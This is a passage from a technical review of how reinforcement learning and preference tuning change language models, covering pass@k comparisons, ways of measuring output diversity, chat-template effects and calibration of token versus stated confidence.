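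Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Base models did worse at temperatures above 1, where their text became less coherent, while the RLVR model's performance changed little. The researchers also raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy, a measure of randomness, matched the base model's. Its scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the gap.

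In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) got a different result on AIME 2024. They trained Qwen2.5 base models by RLVR on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems from six fields. The curves for the base and trained models crossed at k = 64 with 7 billion parameters, but with 32 billion the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra Puzzles, logic grids that are probably rare in pretraining text, RLVR extended the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve.

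Yue and colleagues had found that DAPO-32B fell behind the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the same AIME problems. The two RLVR models had different training data, so the differing results could reflect a real difference between the models. But the sampling settings also differed. Cheng and colleagues normally used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, which removes many of the unlikely tokens that a base model needs for its rare successes. They found that a higher temperature or a larger top-p improved the trained models' scores at large k, and advise treating pass@k as an incomplete indicator of what a model can do. Running both 32-billion-parameter pairs under both settings would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

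The maximum length of an answer can matter even more. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its starting model on the same 1,000 mathematics problems under three limits. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. The trained model led by 19.1 points at k = 1, and the curves didn't cross. The 32,000-token limit cut off few answers, the lead at k = 1 shrank to 7.6 points, and the curves crossed at k = 15.

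On programming problems, two RLVR models beat their starting model at k = 1 when the limit was 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both were significantly worse than the starting model at every k up to 64, because the lower limit cut off more of their answers than of the starting model's. That loss is real for a product that stops at 2,000 tokens, but it is an artifact of the limit when the goal is to measure programming ability.

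### Losses that survive better tests

Yang also retested four of the RLVR models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four models' measured scores fell behind those of their base models at values of k between 25 and 74. For three of them, the gap at higher k was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the fourth it was barely large enough.

A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, gained 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 and lost about two points at k = 128. Neither crossing is likely to be due to chance. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. All four started from models already trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the results are evidence about adding RLVR to such a model rather than to a pretrained one.

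The losses came from a few problems. DeepScaleR failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the starting model hadn't. Yang points out that the crossing disappears without the 33, which is inevitable because removing every lost problem leaves only gains. Nearly all the failed answers were complete and properly formatted, so neither truncation nor the grader caused the failures, and more than half of them repeated a single wrong answer per problem.

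Two AIME problems show how uneven the effect is. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Average accuracy on the pair rose, but the number of problems solved at k = 128 fell from two to one, much as in the invented example.

Yang trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to separate the effects of RLVR from those of other kinds of training, then tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems. A version trained by supervised learning on reference solutions led the base model by 24. GRPO seems to have slightly narrowed the range of problems these small models can solve, an effect that doesn't show up in tests with fewer than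 about 200 attempts.

### Agents that can search

In the studies so far, a model writes each answer without outside help. An agent can look something up, read the result and decide what to do next, so the number of steps in each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to identify the director. If it may search only once per attempt, more attempts generally won't help.

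One study trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, which required searching a small set of paragraphs. One version was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and the other by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where search was available, each attempt could take up to five rounds.

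| Problems | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the two agents' scores crossed in the opposite direction from those in Yue and colleagues' study. The agent trained with reinforcement learning was slightly worse at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%), drew level near k = 4, and led by four points at k = 64. It more often turned the paragraphs it found into a correct answer, but it didn't benefit from longer chains of searches, since both agents improved little after two rounds.

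Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The four-point lead consists of five problems gained and one lost. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A problem that the starting model solves on 1% of attempts would also go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. The contrast with imitation is better supported. Of the dependent-search problems that only one of the two agents solved, the reinforcement learning agent solved nine and the imitating agent solved one.

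Supervised training narrowed the range of problems this search agent could solve but widened the range in Yang's mathematics experiment. Which method preserves a model's range seems to depend on the task and the example solutions, so researchers cannot assume either method's effect in advance.

### Choosing k for the intended use

For an assistant that gives one reply, k should be 1, with the temperature and length limit that users will get. A base model's lead at k = 256 is therefore no reason to prefer it for this use. Testing at k = 1 still requires several samples per question, because one sample is a noisy estimate of the average. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) found in simulations and on competition mathematics that rankings by average accuracy become stable with far fewer samples than rankings by pass@k.

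If a program can check the answers, k should be the number of attempts the developer can run, and the checker has to be accurate enough for that many attempts. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept 1% of wrong programs. Its pass@1000 is 63%. But a thousand attempts will produce on average one correct program and about ten wrong ones that pass the tests, so a program picked from those that pass is usually wrong. Without a checker, a developer may take the most common answer, and then a rare correct answer doesn't help. Cover@0.5 is a better guide here, because an answer that appears in more than half of the attempts always wins the vote.

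Rare successes matter in a model that will receive more reinforcement learning, because the training can make them common. A group of answers that are all wrong gives GRPO no signal about correctness. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a success. Over 20 passes through the data, the model makes 160 attempts at that problem, and the chance of at least one success is 80% even if the model doesn't improve in the meantime. The relevant k is therefore closer to the total number of attempts per problem in the planned run than to the size of one group. A developer choosing between two starting models for such a run has good reason to compare them at k = 160, and to prefer the one with the lower pass@1 if it solves more of the training problems at least once.

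## How diversity is counted

A model that no longer finds rare solutions has lost some variety, but pass@k can show this only where answers are right or wrong. A request for a story, a summary or a holiday idea has many acceptable answers, so researchers take several answers from a model and measure how much they differ.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is a standard reference for the claim that alignment narrows a model's output. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, some with SFT alone and others with RLHF as well. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT. Summaries of different posts were also more alike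 on some measures, which suggests that RLHF made the model write in a similar style whatever the post.

### Words, structure, vectors and meanings

Lexical measures compare wording. The simplest, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of such sequences. Longer texts repeat more phrases, so Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for length. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that random words get a perfect score on one lexical measure.

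Syntactic measures compare structure. For two programs, a researcher can replace the variable names with placeholders, break each program's parse tree into small subtrees, and count how many subtrees the programs share. Replacing a loop with recursion changes this count, but renaming a variable doesn't.

Embedding measures use a second model to turn each text into a vector e, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The diversity of a set of answers is the average, over all pairs, of

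1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

which is zero when two vectors point the same way.

Semantic measures check meaning more directly. One of them uses a model that estimates how likely one sentence is to imply or contradict another. Logical diversity is then

1 − average of [ p(implies) − p(contradicts) ],

which runs from 0, if the sentences all imply one another, to 2, if they all contradict one another. With programs, a researcher can simply run them and compare the results.

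These measures can give different results for the same texts. "The drug reduced deaths" and "The drug never reduced deaths" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. "Fewer patients died on the medication" means much the same as the first sentence but shares almost none of its words.

Measured diversity also depends on which texts a researcher compares. Suppose a model has one fixed joke for each topic. Ten requests for a joke about cats produce the same joke, so the model has no variety within a prompt, but its jokes vary across prompts on different topics. If another developer's model tells the same jokes, there is no variety between the models. A writer who wants ten ideas needs variety within a prompt. A teacher may notice a lack of variety across prompts when thirty students each write their own prompt and still turn in similar essays.

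Le Bronnec and colleagues compare a collection of 4,000 texts from a model with a collection of 4,000 texts written by people. They turn each text into a vector and draw a ball around it that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbor in the same collection. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside at least one ball around a human text, and recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one ball around a model text. Fine-tuning Llama 2 and other models for chat raised precision and lowered recall, so the output was better but covered less of what people write.

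Recall can also be low for reasons other than repetition. When the human texts are ordinary web pages, varied answers written in an assistant's style will still miss many of them. Scattered nonsense can raise recall, because generated texts with distant neighbors get large balls, which can cover more of the human texts.

### More usable programs and more repetition

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters little unless the outputs are usable. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of four real numbers, and asks for a function that takes it, without specifying what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompts: one without examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples and written-out reasoning.

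A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if their outputs match on all the test inputs. Effective semantic diversity is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32.

The researchers also had models write stories from 100 prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories. For a pair, effective semantic diversity is

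quality₁ × quality₂ × (1 − similarity),

with every rating scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models in two sizes each, Meta's chat versions, and the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints after successive training stages. The table gives the change in each measure as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. "Raw difference" ignores quality. It comes from an embedding model for programs and from the judge's similarity ratings for stories.

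| Measure | Programs, base to preference-tuned | Programs, SFT to preference-tuned | Stories, base to preference-tuned | Stories, SFT to preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | −0.77 | −0.83 | +1.34 | +1.48 |
| Raw difference | −2.29 | −1.86 | −4.58 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.29 | +0.77 | +1.53 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning lowers or raises diversity depending on the row and, for lexical diversity, on the kind of text. The direction changed again when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs. Preference-tuned models produced more programs with duplicate meanings than SFT models did, but the two no longer differed significantly in diversity of wording or syntax.

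These results can all be true together. Suppose a base model and an aligned model each write ten programs. Three of the base model's programs are valid, and each does something different. Nine of the aligned model's programs are valid, but they do only five different things, in groups of three, two, two, one and one.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 3 | 9 |
| Different valid programs | 3 | 5 |
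| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of valid programs that differ | 3 of 3 | 31 of 36 |

The aligned model's valid programs repeat more often, but it gives the user two more programs to choose from. An embedding measure would probably rate the base model as more diverse, because that model's seven failures may include half-finished functions, stray comments and unrelated text, whose embeddings are far apart.

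### How much the gain depends on the threshold

The threshold for counting programs as valid and distinct is low. A function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and one that adds 1 differs in meaning from one that adds 2. When Shypula and colleagues repeated the test and required every program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, preference-tuned models still scored higher than SFT models (d = 1.04). But some of the base models' disadvantage may come from the grader, because the researchers had to extract each program from the surrounding text and found this especially hard with base models.

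The programming results are also weaker evidence about RLHF than the label "preference-tuned" suggests. DPO alone did not raise effective semantic diversity significantly above SFT (p = 0.27). Reinforcement learning did (d = 2.49), but that comparison used Tülu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards (RLVR) and came after DPO. A separate comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning showed almost no difference (d = −0.14).

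The raw scores for natural language complicate the result for stories. These are percentages for the smaller Llama 3.1 models, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Quality | Raw difference | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Meta's instruct version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
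| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

Tülu's training roughly doubled the base model's score, but the SFT stage had already done so. Meta's instruct version scored below the base model at both sizes and with all three prompts. Across the 12 matched comparisons of SFT and DPO, effective semantic diversity rose in six and fell in six, with an average change of 0.02 points. This is hard to reconcile with the large, significant gain from DPO (d = 0.96, p = 0.001) that the paper reports for stories. The gain over base models seems better supported than the gain over SFT models, but even that depends on which developer's aligned model a researcher tests.

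Multiplying by both stories' quality also gives quality a lot of weight. If both stories become twice as good, their score quadruples, while halving their similarity at most doubles it if they were no more than half alike to begin with. The score therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a language model judge may give aligned models higher ratings just for their polished style. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may be open to gaming.

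A count with no threshold gives the opposite result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers per prompt to open-ended requests from real chatbot users. On average, the ten answers from Llama-3-8B had 8.13 different meanings, and those from its instruct version had 2.58. A reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 and the instruct model's at 7.62. Wang and colleagues describe this as 5.95 times the quality, but only the difference between reward scores is meaningful, not their ratio.

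By these figures, if all the instruct model's answers were usable, it would offer more usable variety than the base model whenever fewer than roughly 32% of the base model's distinct answers were usable (2.58/8.13). Someone who wants raw material for a novel might accept far more than that, while a company that sends the answers straight to customers might accept far fewer. Which model offers more usable variety therefore depends on who sets the standard for a usable answer.

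### A formula that rewards failure

Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise score, the share of program pairs that differ. They need it because the number of different programs divided by the sample size shrinks as the sample grows. For example, a model that can write only 20 different programs scores at most 20/32 with 32 samples and 20/100 with 100. In the main text, they give a pair a distance of 0 if both programs are invalid, 0 if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, including when only one is valid.

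A model that writes the same working program five times, along with five broken programs, scores 0.56, because 25 of its 45 pairs consist of a working and a broken program. The base model in the earlier example, with three different working programs and seven broken ones, scores 24/45, or 0.53. The formula therefore rates a model with one distinct working program above a model with three.

With many samples, let v be the share of programs that are valid and q the share of valid pairs that differ. The printed formula then gives

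v²q + 2v(1 − v),

where the second term comes entirely from mixed pairs. That term is largest at v = 0.5, where it adds 0.5 to the score, and at v = 0.95 it adds only about 0.1. This can reverse a comparison. If a base model has v = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and an aligned model has v = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the printed formula gives them 0.73 and 0.67. Without the second term, they score 0.23 and 0.49.

The appendix to the paper states the rule correctly, with a distance of 0 if either program is invalid. It also indicates that most of the experiments used the count. The pairwise score was used to analyze only valid programs, so no pair combined a valid program with an invalid one. The error therefore probably didn't affect the main results for programs. But a researcher who copied the formula from the main text could get the opposite result for models that produce a moderate share of valid programs.

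### Thirty-two samples or a hundred

The number of samples can also change the sign of the measured effect, for much the same reason that pass@k curves cross. Suppose a base model writes a valid program 30% of the time, spread evenly over 100 different programs, and an aligned model does so 90% of the time, spread evenly over 20. If a model writes a valid program with probability v, spread evenly over m programs, the expected number of different valid programs in K samples is m[1 − (1 − v/m)^K].

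| Samples | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 32 | 9.2 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

The aligned model is well ahead at 32 samples but behind at 100, when it has almost run out of new programs. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 samples per task, and say that later work should check whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others. Their finding applies to someone who asks for a few dozen ideas, but a developer who wants a million synthetic training examples can't rely on it, particularly because the preference-tuned models already repeated themselves more among valid programs at 32 samples.

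### The effect of the chat template

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chat template reduces the diversity of an aligned model's output. They gave five aligned models the same requests both with the full template and as bare instructions, on nine tasks that included explaining everyday facts, finishing stories and inventing news items. Each model's weights stayed the same, so only the format could change the results.

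The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's embedding diversity doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. (For travel destinations and books, Yun and colleagues measured how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale that their formula limits to 1, yet they report values of up to 4.8. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.)

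To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues tried two formats between the full template and the bare instruction. One replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones, and the other kept only plain labels for the user and the assistant. Replacing the tokens helped a little and plain labels somewhat more, but neither matched the bare instruction. Any prompt that looks like a conversation with an assistant seems to bring back some of the behavior the model learned in alignment training.

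The template can't explain the whole loss of diversity. Tülu 3 8B after SFT, the only model in the group whose name marks it as an SFT checkpoint, scored 0.52 on story prompts with its full template, while the other four models scored between 0.42 and 0.48 without theirs. The models come from different base models, so this only hints that later training stages narrow the output more than the template does.

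Yun and colleagues' diversity scores also have no quality threshold. An aligned model without its template may ignore the request or ramble, and an embedding measure would count that as variety. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 outputs from 16 aligned models without templates, using openings such as "Actually," that suggest no topic. In 6.8% of the outputs, the model ended up repeating a phrase. Models should fail less often when given a clear instruction, but nobody can tell how much of the recovered variety is useful until someone checks the outputs.

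### Are different models alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different developers converge on the same ideas. Asked for a metaphor about time, many models wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Such convergence would be a more serious loss of diversity than repetition within one model, since a user couldn't escape it by switching assistants.

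Kwon and Zou repeated the metaphor test with 14 models, taking 50 answers from each with the chat template and 50 without. With the template, the models again compared time to rivers and weavers. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, and the answers' embeddings were much more spread out when plotted. Kwon and Zou describe this as the opposite of the earlier trend.

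The evidence is thin because it consists of one prompt and a plot with no score. A wider spread also doesn't show that the models differ. If all 14 models drew on the same long list of metaphors, their answers would be widely spread, but a user would gain nothing by switching models. To measure variety between models, a researcher has to compare the distance between answers from two different models with the distance between two answers from the same model.

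Kwon and Zou's main experiment gives better evidence that models differ. Without templates, programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, while Llama models wrote more literature than any other subject. A simple classifier identified the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time. Kwon and Zou didn't train the same classifier on outputs produced with templates, so its accuracy doesn't show how much templates hide these differences. Because all 16 models were aligned, the experiment also can't show whether alignment training made the families more alike.

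### When less variety is an improvement

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the same kind of test as Kirk and colleagues, again with 500 prompts and 16 summaries for each. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and studied how well the training carried over to news articles. Embedding diversity was 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.32 after ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one step.

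The choice of SFT data made a similar difference. An SFT model trained on both Reddit posts and news articles scored only 0.31. The ORPO model looks very slightly more varied than that baseline, but much less varied than the Reddit-only one.

Diversity fell furthest when the researchers replaced the human preferences with artificial ones. For each news article, they treated a larger model's summary as preferred and the original human summary as rejected. Embedding diversity was only 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO and similar methods, but 0.22 after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF. Logical diversity fell much less. It was 0.88, compared with 1.05 to 1.10 after SFT on data that included news.

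Whether a drop in logical diversity is good or bad depends on what the texts are for, which the researcher has to specify. A drop may be welcome in summaries, since sixteen accurate summaries of one article shouldn't contradict one another, and Karouzos and colleagues read the lower score as a sign of consistency. The same drop would be a loss in a set of arguments about a disputed question.

The models trained on artificial preferences also became repetitive across prompts. About 10% of their summaries started with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues and recommends. Only about 0.2% of the human summaries followed this pattern, compared with 10.5% of the larger model's. The smaller model had copied the pattern from the larger one, its teacher, so the source of the training data explains the repetition here better than preference tuning itself does. The language model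 that judged quality read the summaries one at a time. Each was fluent on its own, and they received some of the highest scores in the study.

### One long answer or many short ones

All the measures so far compare whole answers with each other, so they can miss variety within an answer. Suppose ten people ask where to go on holiday. A base model names one place in each answer, different each time, while an aligned model gives everyone the same list of five. The aligned model's answers don't vary, but each person learns of five places instead of one. Someone who read all ten answers would learn of ten places from the base model and five from the aligned model.

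Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that two changes in how models answer explain much of the reported loss of diversity. They found that aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer answers that combine information a base model spreads over several. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information. They also got base models to write much the same answers as aligned ones by adding examples and hints about the content to the prompt.

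This account works well for questions that ask for information, where a longer answer can include more of it, but not for tasks that call for a single choice. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model can't make up for a predictable move by listing all three.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked base and aligned models to pick random numbers, play games in which a predictable player loses, and write poems. Aligned models favored the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game positions. Readers found the aligned models' poems more pleasant and the base models' more original. Whether alignment appears to improve or worsen the poems therefore depends on whether researchers score them for pleasantness or originality.

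### The loss that survives

The random-number task is the clearest case, because every number in the range is a valid answer and a quality threshold removes nothing. The model in the earlier example answers 7 about 60% of the time. If it spreads its other answers evenly, two of its answers differ 62% of the time, compared with 90% for a fair draw. A longer answer wouldn't help either, since the user asked for one number.

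The other studies give less direct evidence of a similar loss on richer tasks. Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates among the valid programs of preference-tuned models than among those of SFT models. Raw embedding diversity fell in their study, as it did in the studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Karouzos and colleagues. Across the different measures, the results support a narrow claim that acceptable answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike in meaning when alignment training includes preference tuning. The size of the effect depends on the chat template and the training data.

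The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that aligned models offer users less variety. Aligned models often produce enough additional usable answers to outweigh their repetition, at least in a few dozen samples, and one of their answers may cover what several base-model answers would. Alignment doesn't consistently reduce lexical variety either, since the effect reversed between programs and stories. Whether alignment makes different developers' models more alike is still unknown, because the studies of that question compared aligned models only with one another.

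The remaining loss of diversity may be easier to repair than a loss of ability. Wang and colleagues let a base model and its aligned version write an answer together, switching between them token by token. In one variant of the method, the base model chooses the next token whenever its most probable token falls below a set probability, which tends to happen where several continuations are plausible. The best variant improved a combined score for diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest other method that needs no further training. However, a developer has to keep the base model and run it alongside the aligned one.

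## Which confidence signal is tested for calibration

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often its answers agree. Training that narrows a model's output can make it look overconfident by this measure, because it gives nearly the same answer every time, whether or not the answer is right. The same model may still write "60%" when a user asks how sure it is.

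The usual claim doesn't separate these cases. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states it in a heading, "Post-Training Degrades Calibration". Researchers can measure confidence with token probabilities (token confidence) or with what the model writes when asked how confident it is (verbalized confidence). They can also use sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers that match. Some train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

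### A wrong scale or lost information

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and measures how far each group's average confidence is from its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. The AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

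AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and has a confidence of 0.95 every time. The ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Changing every 0.95 to 0.70 reduces the ECE to zero, but the ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. This is no better than chance, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

A second model also gets 70 right. Its confidence is 0.99 on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.91 on the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is also 0.25, but its AUROC is 0.74. Rescaling 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.91 to 0.50 removes the calibration error, and a user can then double-check the answers marked 0.50. Rescaling can't make the first model's confidence useful in this way, because it carries no information about which answers are wrong.

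Training can therefore improve one metric while worsening the other. If training made the second model always report 0.70, its ECE would improve from 0.25 to zero, but its AUROC would fall from 0.74 to 0.5. ECE also changes with accuracy, even when confidence stays the same. If a model keeps reporting 0.95 while its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Early before-and-after results

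*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. An RLHF model trained from the same base models looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a question with two options, the adjustment turns a 95% probability into 76%. It keeps two-option answers in the same order of confidence, so its success suggests that RLHF had mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities.

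Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, later argued that the size of the distortion varies. They predicted a separate temperature for each token and reported that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

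The base models' good calibration also depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, so a base model tested that way would have been a much weaker baseline.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots accuracy against confidence on part of MMLU, measuring confidence as the probability the model gives each answer letter, A to D. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy. OpenAI reports that calibration was significantly worse after post-training. A large fall in accuracy probably doesn't explain this, since the base and RLHF models scored about the same on exams, though the exam questions were different from those in the calibration test.

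In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reproduced the loss of calibration with Llama-2-70B. The chat version's token probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. They then asked five aligned models to write down a probability for each answer. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. "Sampled" confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The researchers used it because most of the companies didn't release token probabilities. In the "four guesses" condition, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the one it rated most probable counted as its answer.

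| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated, one guess | ECE, stated, four guesses | AUC, sampled | AUC, stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .256 | .234 | .065 | .752 | .763 |
| GPT-4 | .219 | .201 | .056 | .820 | .815 |
| Claude 1 | .216 | .265 | .151 | .786 | .667 |
| Claude 2 | .181 | .204 | .048 | .762 | .711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | .266 | .196 | .105 | .707 | .648 |

When the prompt asked for four guesses, stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) for all five models. When it asked for one guess, stated confidence had the higher ECE for both Claude models, so which signal looks better depends on the wording of the prompt. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks still test stated confidence with a single prompt template.

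The choice of metric matters too. The AUC in the table is the average accuracy as a researcher accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. By that measure, stated confidence was worse for four of the five models, though only slightly for GPT-4. (This AUC differs from AUROC because a model with more right answers scores higher even if it ranks them no better.)

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a probability. If an answer's true probability is 95%, it will appear in all ten samples about 60% of the time, giving an estimate of 100% that temperature scaling can't lower. Using twenty samples didn't meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration, but sampling was still a different measurement from the token probabilities in the GPT-4 report.

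### How both claims can be true

"RLHF ruins calibration" and "aligned models state usable confidence" sound contradictory, but they compare different things. The evidence for the first compares two models on one signal, while the evidence for the second compares two signals within one model. These invented ECEs are compatible with both:

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.03 | 0.15 |
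| Stated confidence | unknown | 0.08 |

Alignment training has made token confidence much less calibrated, and the aligned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token confidence. A user who can read token probabilities would still get the best-calibrated confidence from the base model. If the aligned model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.02, that user would get slightly better calibration from the aligned model. A user who sees only text might care most about the missing ECE for the base model's stated confidence, which would show whether alignment training improved the model's ability to state its confidence.

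A stated probability is hard to get from base models because many don't give one when asked. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompted five base models for an answer and a probability, and 97% of the replies from one model were usable but only 12% from another. The replies that follow the instructions may not be typical of the rest.

### The same answer in three contexts

In their main experiment, Kim and Kang tested five aligned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and parts of MMLU, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model answered each question once and stated its confidence, using one of Tian and colleagues' prompts. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed. Most earlier studies instead changed the prompt, which also changed the answers.

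The model's token confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, was measured in three contexts that differed only in the text before the answer. In the bare context, the user's message contained the question and "Answer:", and the model's reply began with the answer. The second context moved "Answer:" into the reply. The third restored the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, and put "Guess:" before the answer. The model had produced its answer in this third context.

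| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | "Answer:" in the reply | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | .149 | .185 | .732 |
| Token ECE | .309 | .297 | .308 |
| Token AUROC | .568 | .549 | .757 |
| Stated ECE | .433 | .433 | .433 |
| Stated AUROC | .702 | .702 | .702 |

The prompt made a large difference to token confidence, which was usually too low with the bare question and too high in all 20 combinations with the original prompt. The average token ECE hardly changed because these opposite errors happened to be about the same size on average.

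Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by an average of .287 within individual combinations. The gap averaged .304 with the bare question, so the choice of context mattered about as much as the difference being measured. In 8 of the 20 combinations, switching changed which signal was better calibrated, and the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero in both contexts.

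A change of scale can't explain all of this, because the token AUROC rose in every combination, from .568 to .757 on average, and rescaling alone would have left it unchanged. Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token confidence did with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. Measured by AUROC, there were another eight clear flips and five that could be due to chance.

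### The effect of asking for a short answer

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. This ablation used the same answers throughout. Here are the average token AUROCs:

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 | .611 |
| Question and a request for only a short guess | .722 | .719 |
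| Original prompt without the request for a probability | .742 | .759 |
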